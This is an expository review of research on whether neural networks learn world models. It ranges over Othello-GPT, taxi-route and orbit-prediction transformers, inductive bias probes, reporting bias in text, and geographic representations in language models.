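A world model can be causal without determining the whole output. In 2017, researchers studying a network trained to predict the text of Amazon reviews found a single unit that tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network produced positive text when the unit was set to one and negative text when it was set to zero, although the unit alone did not determine the next letter. A world model can also be local, working only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

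Their definition does not require the network to simulate the effects of actions, and perfect performance is not enough to meet it. A lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses, but they think it unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. They accept that Othello-GPT also uses brittle heuristics, so they think its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

Mitchell sets a higher standard. She wants a world model to be abstract and easy to use, as well as causal, and one of the definitions she quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* requires "algorithmically efficient forms". Among other researchers' frameworks, *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) defines the problem in terms of the hidden variables that generate the data. Othello-GPT has a world model if the term requires only that the network track the board's state and use it to choose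 moves, but the students' findings are evidence against it if the model must also be compact and general.

### Several games in one network

Later work makes it unlikely that the Othello-GPT result was a fluke. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) cites replications with other network designs and similar representations in chess-playing networks. The chess results make it more plausible that ChessFormer tracked the board too. Mitchell mentions comparable evidence from maze-solving networks, but she thinks heuristics may explain how both the chess and maze networks perform.

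*MetaOthello* tests whether the board representation is tied to one set of rules. The researchers trained networks on pairs of rule sets, with 20 million games played under each. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs in a line. Another variant removes trapped discs from the board and lets players move next to any of their own discs.

The network largely used one board representation for both games. When Chawla and colleagues edited this representation in one game using a probe trained on the other, the predicted moves changed almost as accurately as when they used the first game's own probe. Some opening sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers found activity in the middle layers that indicated which game was in progress, and changing it switched which game's rules the network applied.

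A third variant kept the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. The probes for the two versions initially looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. A rotation, which turns all the lists of numbers together without changing the distances between them, raised the similarity to 0.98. Random probes reached only 0.68 after the best rotation. Applying one such rotation to the network's activity during an ordinary game produced near-perfect predictions for the scrambled game at every layer but the last. The network had evidently learned a structure common to both games, despite their different move names.

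This weakens the view that Othello-GPT's board is only a by-product of particular sequences of names. It does not show that the network could adapt to a new game, because training included millions of examples of both games in each pair. It also concerns how the network stores the board, so the rules it uses to compute the board could still be local. Researchers later tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn a new task.

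### An unusually good training set

Othello-GPT is strong evidence against the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can't model the domain behind them. But it had much better training data than most systems get. The random games were free of errors and covered a wide range of positions, and the moves always determined the board exactly. Training also rewarded the network for tracking the board, because the board determines which moves are legal.

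The championship network did worse with less suitable data. Its games were also error-free, but there were about 180 times fewer of them, and strong players avoid many legal moves. Its best probe error was more than five times that of the random-games network, and it chose illegal moves about 500 times as often. Li and colleagues did not vary the number and kind of games separately, so it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

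Enzyme labels contain copied mistakes and few gene pairs have been measured, so both are much poorer data than Othello moves. Written text mixes true and false statements, and a language model can predict many words from grammar and common phrases alone. Its training therefore rewards tracking the world less directly than Othello-GPT's training rewarded tracking the board.

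## Accurate predictions of routes and orbits without the right map or law

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard found that a network can answer almost every test question correctly without having a coherent model of its domain. One study used directions through Manhattan, and the other used the orbits of planets. As with Othello, the training data were correct, apart from some rounding of the planets' positions, so copied errors cannot explain the results.

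### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and computed a route for each trip on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a list of its start, its destination, the compass direction of every step and an end marker. They then trained transformers to predict the next item in these lists, without giving them the map.

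A transformer trained on shortest routes gave a valid route for 99 per cent of trips absent from training, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the transformer's internal activity with 91 per cent accuracy.

Predicting legal next steps is weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the position makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are seldom full.

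The researchers therefore used two stricter tests. The compression score measures whether the network allows the same onward routes from an intersection whichever route led there, as a network with a correct map should. The distinction score measures whether the network can tell two situations apart by finding the onward routes that are possible in one but not in the other. A perfect map would score 1 on both.

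They also tested detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, making sure the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per step | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
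| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1 per cent of the streets cut accuracy to 67 per cent. But the published experiment changed individual turns, not the street map, and accuracy fell only in the networks trained on efficient routes.

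The researchers used a network's directions for 6,400 trips to draw the street map that its routes implied. They kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise be followed. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. The researchers then drew a second map from correct routes into which they had inserted random mistakes at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors by a system with the right map.

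### Efficient routes and random walks

Networks trained on random walks coped with detours far better than those trained only on efficient routes, which contain no wrong turns and so give no examples of recovering from one. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference between the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues' study. The network trained on random games played almost perfectly when forced to change moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

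The Manhattan comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the random-walk network also trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route network and had 1.5 billion weights instead of 89 million. But the network trained with simulated traffic also had 1.5 billion weights and ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network, and it handled detours no better than that network did. Variety therefore probably mattered more than the number of weights or routes, although the random-walk network still had three times as many routes as the simulated-traffic network.

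The random-walk network produced the map with impossible streets, yet it gave valid routes 97 per cent of the time even with a 50 per cent chance of a detour at every step. A network can thus handle detours reliably even when its routes imply an incoherent map. The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 indicates the fault, because it means that about half the time the network treated the same situation differently depending on the route that led there.

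The researchers found a similar gap in commercial language models, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. The study did not test any model released after mid-2024.

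### Kepler's curves and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This predicts where a planet will be but does not explain why it follows that curve. Isaac Newton later proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses. It also answers questions that the ellipses cannot, such as how an orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

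In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits takes the same step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies every week or every six months. The data left out masses, velocities and forces. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bins, much as a language model predicts the next word.

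The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. A baseline that repeats the last position also does fairly well, because planets move little between observations. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

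### The inductive bias probe

To find out what lay behind these predictions, the researchers examined how the network extended a few examples of a new task. A physicist who knows Newton's laws would expect the answer to depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the state of the system. A network that had learned the same world model should have an inductive bias towards answers that depend on this state. Despite its name, the inductive bias probe does not read internal activity as the probes in the Othello studies did. It works by repeated retraining:

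1. The researchers choose a world model to test, which specifies the state behind every input.
2. They invent a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state. In the simplest version, they toss a coin for each state and label all inputs in that state 0 or 1.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. They record the copy's answers to inputs outside the dataset.
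5. They repeat this with 100 invented datasets and compare the answers to pairs of inputs.

No single answer to a new input is correct, because the coin tosses for other states could have gone either way. What matters is whether the answers to two inputs agree. The first score, R-IB, measures whether the network respects the state:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state).

The second, D-IB, measures whether it distinguishes different states:

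D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

One of the test domains is a line of numbered positions. A walker starts at position 1, and each move takes it one step right (R) or left (L), or leaves it in place. List A is "R", list B is "R, R, L" and list C is "R, R". A and B both end at position 2, and C ends at position 3. The table gives invented answers from two networks after fine-tuning on four datasets. One network tracks the position, and the other uses only the last move.

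| Dataset | Position tracker: A, B, C | Last-move heuristic: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The position tracker always gives A and B the same answer, so its R-IB is 1. The heuristic does so in only two of the four datasets, so its R-IB is 0.5. D-IB compares A with C and B with C. The tracker's answers differ in four of the eight comparisons, which gives 0.5, and the heuristic's differ in two, which gives 0.25. A perfect tracker can average at most 0.5 on D-IB because two coin tosses match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both scores because a network that gave every input the same answer would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

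The states of a solar system vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers used simple numerical functions of the state instead of coin tosses. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple program that received the true state. If the network generalized from the examples based on state, its answers to two inputs would be close whenever the oracle's were. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

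### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force directly. In one test on the eight planets of our solar system, they gave the network the correct force at 1 per cent of the points on each orbit. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. This removes the planet's mass from the problem, so the scaled force can be calculated from the positions the network receives, but the network's predictions were poor.

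In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression to look for a formula that the network's predictions followed. In symbolic regression, software searches through combinations of basic operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The researchers ran it on five samples of the predictions.

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
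|---|---|
| Newton's law | m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup> |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m<sub>2</sub>) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. However, a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so they all came from one function. The formulas may be five poor approximations of that function. They are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it switched between laws.

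Symbolic regression recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method could work. The oracle was a nearest-neighbour program that made each prediction from the two labelled examples with the most similar states. Its success shows that retrieval can reproduce a physical law if it measures similarity by the right quantities. The oracle had an advantage over the network because its input included the masses. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network could not infer it from the planet's path. To compensate, the researchers gave the network two correct forces from every test orbit.

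They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. The network's force predictions followed m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

The researchers tried a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and ten force values, but was not told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, since it appears in many texts, but they failed to recognise that it applied.

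### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

The line of positions and Othello allow a more exact test because their states are easy to list. Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network on each. On a line with five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, and in Othello it was legal at least 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the rescaled scores for three of the five kinds. An LSTM and Mamba-2 process a sequence item by item and keep a running summary, while a transformer can access all the earlier items.

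| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks did well on lines with very few positions and worse as the number of positions rose. The transformer consistently did worst on the line, a task better suited to keeping a running count than to searching through earlier moves. In Othello, training on 20 million games didn't improve the transformer's ability to treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

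Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and training on moves doesn't immediately reward the network for distinguishing them. They therefore split D-IB into two parts. The trained transformer scored 0.63 on different boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves. All five kinds of network showed this gap. It also appeared in the results for the line, where the middle positions all allow the same moves.

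The researchers saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board. Many of its boards had discs of the wrong colour but exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The network had recovered only as much of the board as it needed for its original task, predicting legal next moves. This need not conflict with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, which showed that a network can use a board representation to choose legal moves. Such a network may still fail to use the whole board when fine-tuned on a few examples of an unrelated task.

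The probe's scores also call for caution because they depend on the training procedure as well as the network. With 10 fine-tuning examples, the trained Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36; with 500, the figures were 0.58 and 0.85. To prevent an easy shortcut, the researchers used 210 Othello openings made from the same ten moves in different orders, so the test provides little evidence about later positions.

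Earlier training helped on more natural tasks. When the researchers trained transformers to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the one already trained on Othello moves was 95.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. It also did better at comparing the top and bottom halves of the board and at counting discs along the edges. Networks with better probe scores tended to do better on these tasks, which supports the probe, but the comparison covers only a few designs. The transformer trained on Othello moves had evidently learned something reusable about the board, even though its probe scores were no better than those of the one without that training.

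### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law but attribute the failure to its setup. They first criticise the division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The bins cover 100 astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each is about 0.014 units wide. The network treats each bin as a token, like a word in a vocabulary, and represents it by a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. Before training, these lists therefore contain no information about which bins are close together, and the network has to learn this from the data.

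Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had learned the coordinates only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of about 0.86. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using the recovered coordinates, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with such a distorted map cannot compute distances reliably, and so cannot compute forces that depend on distance.

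To see when a good map emerges, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line. Let V be the number of bins and D the number of tokens in the training data. The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D<sup>−1.15</sup> V<sup>1.33</sup>.

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and bringing it back down takes about 2.2 times as much training data. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped less as the dataset grew. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each token did not help.

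The distorted map could plausibly handicap the network, but it may not be the "deal breaker" that Liu and colleagues call it. Token representations are only the network's first stage, and its later layers predicted positions almost perfectly, so those layers must have handled nearby bins correctly when making these predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could also store the map in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

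Liu and colleagues' remedy was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa's team had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as the next inputs. In their trials, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this drift by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every training set size they tried.

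### Long windows and short windows

Better coordinates alone did not lead networks to learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues trained networks on single planets orbiting a fixed sun and varied the context length, the number of past positions given to the network. They then used linear probes to look for the strength and direction of the gravitational force, and for the size, shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit.

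| Past positions visible | Best R² for force | Best R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long window, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With a short window, it seems to compute the force and use that to find the next position. Windows of intermediate length gave results between these two.

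The reason for choosing two positions lies in the physics. For a short time step Δt,

r<sub>next</sub> ≈ 2r<sub>now</sub> − r<sub>previous</sub> + aΔt<sup>2</sup>,

where r is the planet's position. The first two terms on the right give the place it would reach by moving in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path towards the sun, and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two past positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that the network can work out the force from the planet's current position.

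The long-window networks predicted more accurately, especially many steps ahead, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by an error in any one of them. Training for accuracy therefore does not push a long-window network toward Newton's method. This is the clearest support for Vafa and colleagues' point that accurate prediction does not show that a network has learned the governing law.

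A network that fits ellipses does more than look up stored orbits. The size and shape of the ellipse are real properties of the planet's motion, and tracking them gives good predictions for new orbits. Such a network could count as a partial world model, in the sense that it tracks the domain's states. But fitting ellipses is not enough to answer questions about causes, such as how a heavier sun would change the orbit. Liu and colleagues also found the ellipses in their own networks, so it is uncertain whether the network that Vafa's team trained used them too.

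### Whether the short window builds in the answer

Liu and colleagues call their three choices minimal, and the lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes them as general principles that contain little direct knowledge of the laws to be discovered. That is fair for continuous coordinates and noisy inputs, which would suit almost any moving object, but a window of exactly two positions is more specific. They chose it because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two. Someone who did not know the law and chose the most accurate network would have picked a long window and ended up with ellipses.

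The network still had to learn from the orbits how the force varies with distance, because the short window does not supply that law. Two positions would also be enough if gravity weakened in proportion to distance instead of its square, or if a spring held the planet to the sun. Lemos and colleagues built in much more. In their 2023 study, which Vafa and colleagues cite, a network recovered the law of gravity after they had built Newton's laws of motion into its structure.

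The probe results may also overstate the short-window network's use of force. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives the acceleration from three positions using only addition and subtraction. A linear probe could therefore recover an approximate force from any network whose activity contains the two inputs and an accurate prediction, whether or not the network used the force to make it. The approximation is poor for planets that pass close to the sun, where one time step covers a large part of the curve, so it may not explain an R² as high as 0.999.

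The score of 0.9 for the long-window network is harder to interpret. On a circular orbit of fixed size, each component of the force is proportional to the matching coordinate, so a probe could read it straight from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues generally for comparing probes with what simpler information would allow. It re-examined Othello-GPT and found that a linear probe for black and white discs, with an accuracy of about 0.75, did no better than is possible from knowing only where each player had placed discs and ignoring the flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" easily beat the same baseline.

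*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) shows that, in networks trained on board games, the board a probe recovers can disagree with the moves the network treats as possible, which is another reason to be cautious about probe results. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks or edit the networks' activity to test whether changing the force changed the orbit, although Li and colleagues had run a similar editing test with Othello discs.

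The two orbit studies also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues used one planet, one time interval and a sun of constant mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Their network therefore could not learn how force depends on mass, which is also part of Newton's law. Their results show that a transformer can represent gravitational force in this simpler setting, but not that the same changes would work for the larger network.

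In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and a long window in a network of about the same size, but also trained it to predict each planet's angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant along an orbit. Its forecasts improved, even though it made them only by predicting the next token. Adding a component that calculated how bodies move relative to one another also helped. Bins and long windows therefore do not rule out better orbit forecasts, but Christou and colleagues supplied more physics than Liu and colleagues, including correct values of the angular momentum. They also warn that better readings of a physical quantity do not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

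The experiments do not show that today's AI models in general cannot understand the world, though The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes the original orbit network's failure to encode Newton's laws as powerful evidence against the idea that they can. That network had a particular encoding and a long window, and was trained only to predict positions. What a network learns beyond its predictions depends on such choices as well as on the data. On the line of positions, LSTMs did much better than transformers with the same data, and changing the encoding and the window shifted Liu and colleagues' transformers from modelling ellipses towards modelling forces.

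## Colour, place and common errors learned from text

A language model trained only on text learns about the world from a less direct record than game moves or the positions of planets. People write for readers who already know what a banana looks like, so they leave out much of the physical world, and some of what they do write is false.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers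 in that islander's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it gets by with the kind of praise earlier inventions received. Then a bear attacks, and the islander, who has only a few sticks, asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and cannot help. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language, and the octopus has only had access to the expressions.

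The octopus could fail the bear test for two reasons. It has never met a bear, and the islanders seem never to have discussed how to fight one. Most people who know what to do about a bear learned it from other people's words, and the internet contains plenty of such advice. The octopus's failure therefore shows that small talk contains too little information about bears. It is less clear that a far larger body of text would have the same gap.

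*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) replies that "understanding" covers several abilities. It argues that text is enough for structural knowledge, while acting in the world also takes motor skills connected to words. Relations alone can carry a lot of structure. For example, a road atlas's mileage table lists only the distances between towns, but anyone with a ruler and a pair of compasses can redraw the map from it. Distances do not show which way is north, so the new map may be upside down or mirrored, but its shape will be right. The pattern of which words occur together might similarly preserve the layout of the things they describe.

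*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the internal representations of a language model and a separately trained image model line up closely after a simple linear transformation. This suggests that text carries structure from the visible world. The result is weaker evidence that the octopus could work out which word goes with which object, because the octopus would have to find the right transformation without seeing any pictures.

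### Green bananas

Even a very large collection of text has systematic gaps, because people seldom state the obvious. Researchers call this reporting bias. For example, "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe", although breathing is far more common.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, measured the effect for colour. They found "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, presumably because writers mention the colour only when it is unusual. They asked online workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. In the books, a colour word preceded 20.3 per cent of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars, but 5.6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots.

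A program that chose the colour most often written before an object's name would be right for 43.9 per cent of the single-colour objects. The best versions of three small language models scored between 34.3 and 42.9 per cent, no better than this baseline, as the argument from imperfect records predicts. Models that had also learned from pictures were less affected by the bias but still showed it.

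Larger models did much better on the same objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave models five worked examples before each question. The smallest GPT-3 was right for 19.7 per cent of single-colour objects and the largest for 82.3 per cent. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 80.8 per cent. The researchers examined ten of its errors and found only one clear mistake, a claim that picnic baskets are red. Across all 521 objects, the largest models' answers were closer to people's judgments than to the colour counts in books, while the reverse was true of smaller models.

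The counts covered only phrases of two or three words, such as "yellow banana". Books also contain longer passages that show ripe bananas are yellow, and the large models may have been better at using those passages. The models may also have learned that a word like "most" signals the typical colour. Either way, they were no longer copying the most frequent pairing, even though nobody had corrected the text.

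Scale doesn't fill every gap in the training data. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from captioned pictures. People write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left, and "a group of cats" without counting them. They also have little reason to mention what is absent or what will happen next. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures, the researchers estimate that only 0.1 per cent of captions express a spatial relation visible in the picture, while 3.2 per cent contain the word "black".

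Open models scored on average 54 percentage points below people on tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time. Adding data, weights or captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. Kamath and colleagues think colour is easier because black looks much the same on a shoe and a horse, so a model can combine what it learned from each. By contrast, the moment before a football match looks nothing like the moment before an exam. Caption writers given more explicit instructions mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often for the same pictures, and models improved when trained on captions written to include the missing information.

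### Similarities between colours

A model could store the fact that bananas are yellow as an isolated fact. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested for knowledge of how similar colours look to one another, which is closer to the mileage table. They used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. They placed each of the 18 most common colour terms at the average position of the samples given that name in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look.

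The researchers then compared similarity in CIELAB with similarity in the activity of three text-only language models for all 153 pairs of terms. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.33. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings match on about two-thirds of comparisons, such as whether orange and red are more alike than orange and blue, compared with half by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the match disappeared.

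Text therefore preserves some of the structure of colour, but simple word statistics capture much of it too. Counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17, and fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, reached 0.23. The 0.33 came from the best layer of one model when it processed each colour word alone, and in that condition the average across layers was close to zero. When the words were in sentences, the models' results varied less, but the best were only slightly above fastText's.

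### A map inside Llama 2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports a larger test, using geography. Gurnee and Tegmark entered the names of 39,585 places into Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the internal activity at the end of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from this activity, then tested it on names it had not been trained on. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, R² was 0.911 for these locations. R² was 0.835 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.359 for the positions of buildings and other sites within New York City, most of which are obscure.

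A probe can score well even if the model has no map. If the model's activity indicates only which country a place is in, the probe can learn where each country lies from its training examples and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole countries when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to get the direction of a missing country right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

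In a smaller Llama 2 model, they also fixed the activity of a single unit at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book appeared. This was enough to change the predicted decade, so the model seems to use its representation of dates. They did not run this test on places.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, argues that the map could come from word associations alone. He repeated the probe tests with fixed word vectors like fastText's, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. He also tried vectors trained on Wikipedia that each represent one particular place, so places with the same name have different vectors. Neither method uses a network to process the name in context. The table compares them on the same 5,984 places.

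| Source of the probe's input | R² for latitude and longitude | Typical (median) error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia vector for the particular place | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, language model with 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2, version with 7 billion weights | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km |

Word associations evidently contain rough information about where places are. Barenholtz found that the names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and the names of places further west had vectors closer to those of American universities, although none of these words states a longitude. He also calculated that a predictor told only the correct country would reach an R² of about 0.96, so even the best score in the table could be reached without knowing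 where places lie within a country. When he left out a whole continent, every method did worse than always guessing the average position of the missing places.

However, the language models were much more precise. Pythia's typical error was half that of the Wikipedia vectors, even though the vectors had the advantage of each name already being matched to the right place. In another test, Barenholtz removed everything in Llama 2's activity that indicated the country and trained a new probe on the rest. Its predictions still correlated at more than 0.5 with the true positions of places within their countries. Also removing the structure shared with word vectors lowered this correlation but did not eliminate it. Barenholtz claims that a successful probe does not establish that a language model has a model of the world, but does not claim that language models lack one.

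The objection also explains how a map can get into text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between them. It proves that word vectors trained on such data will take on a map-like shape, and it finds similar shapes in larger language models. If the statistics follow the map, a model can learn the map by learning the statistics, but someone still has to show that a model can use it to answer questions. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, a September 2026 study of dates and places, does not show this either, and it lists grammatical variation among the possible explanations for its results on time.

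### Working out the name of City 50337

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can use its knowledge of geography to work out a fact it has not been told. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos invented labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, which gave only the city's distance or direction from known cities. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. Afterwards, without showing the model these examples again, they asked it which real city a label stood for, which country that city was in and what people commonly ate there.

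No single example was enough to identify the unknown city. A distance of 16,900 kilometres from Sydney puts it somewhere on a circle that crosses several countries. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which normally meets the first at two points, and a third distance can show which point is right. A compass direction narrows the search but does not identify the city. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not copy the country of a close neighbour. They also added small errors to the distances so that they would not exactly match figures in the model's earlier training text.

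The model was consistently more likely to give the correct city, country and food for a label than to give those same answers for other labels. Its estimates of distances to faraway known cities were off by 283 kilometres on average. It had therefore combined evidence from many separate examples with what it already knew, and used the result to answer questions unlike any in the new training data.

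This counts against simple nearest-neighbour matching, but it does not prove that the model worked out the position on an internal map. GPT-3.5's original training data probably included many distances from Paris, and the model could have identified City 50337 because its distances were nearly the same. That would still be an inference from scattered evidence, but it would need no geometry. The model's predictions were also worse for known cities within 2,000 kilometres, although a reliable map should have handled these. The researchers suggest that the model had trouble giving distances shorter than any in the new training data.

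The study also included tasks unrelated to geography. Models trained on single coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on input-output pairs from a hidden numerical function could sometimes produce a definition of the function. But they failed to learn some functions at all, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models. When the researchers instead put up to 200 training examples into the prompt and did not let GPT-3.5 write out its reasoning, it essentially failed to identify the cities. The inference therefore seems to have taken place during training, while the network's weights were changing.

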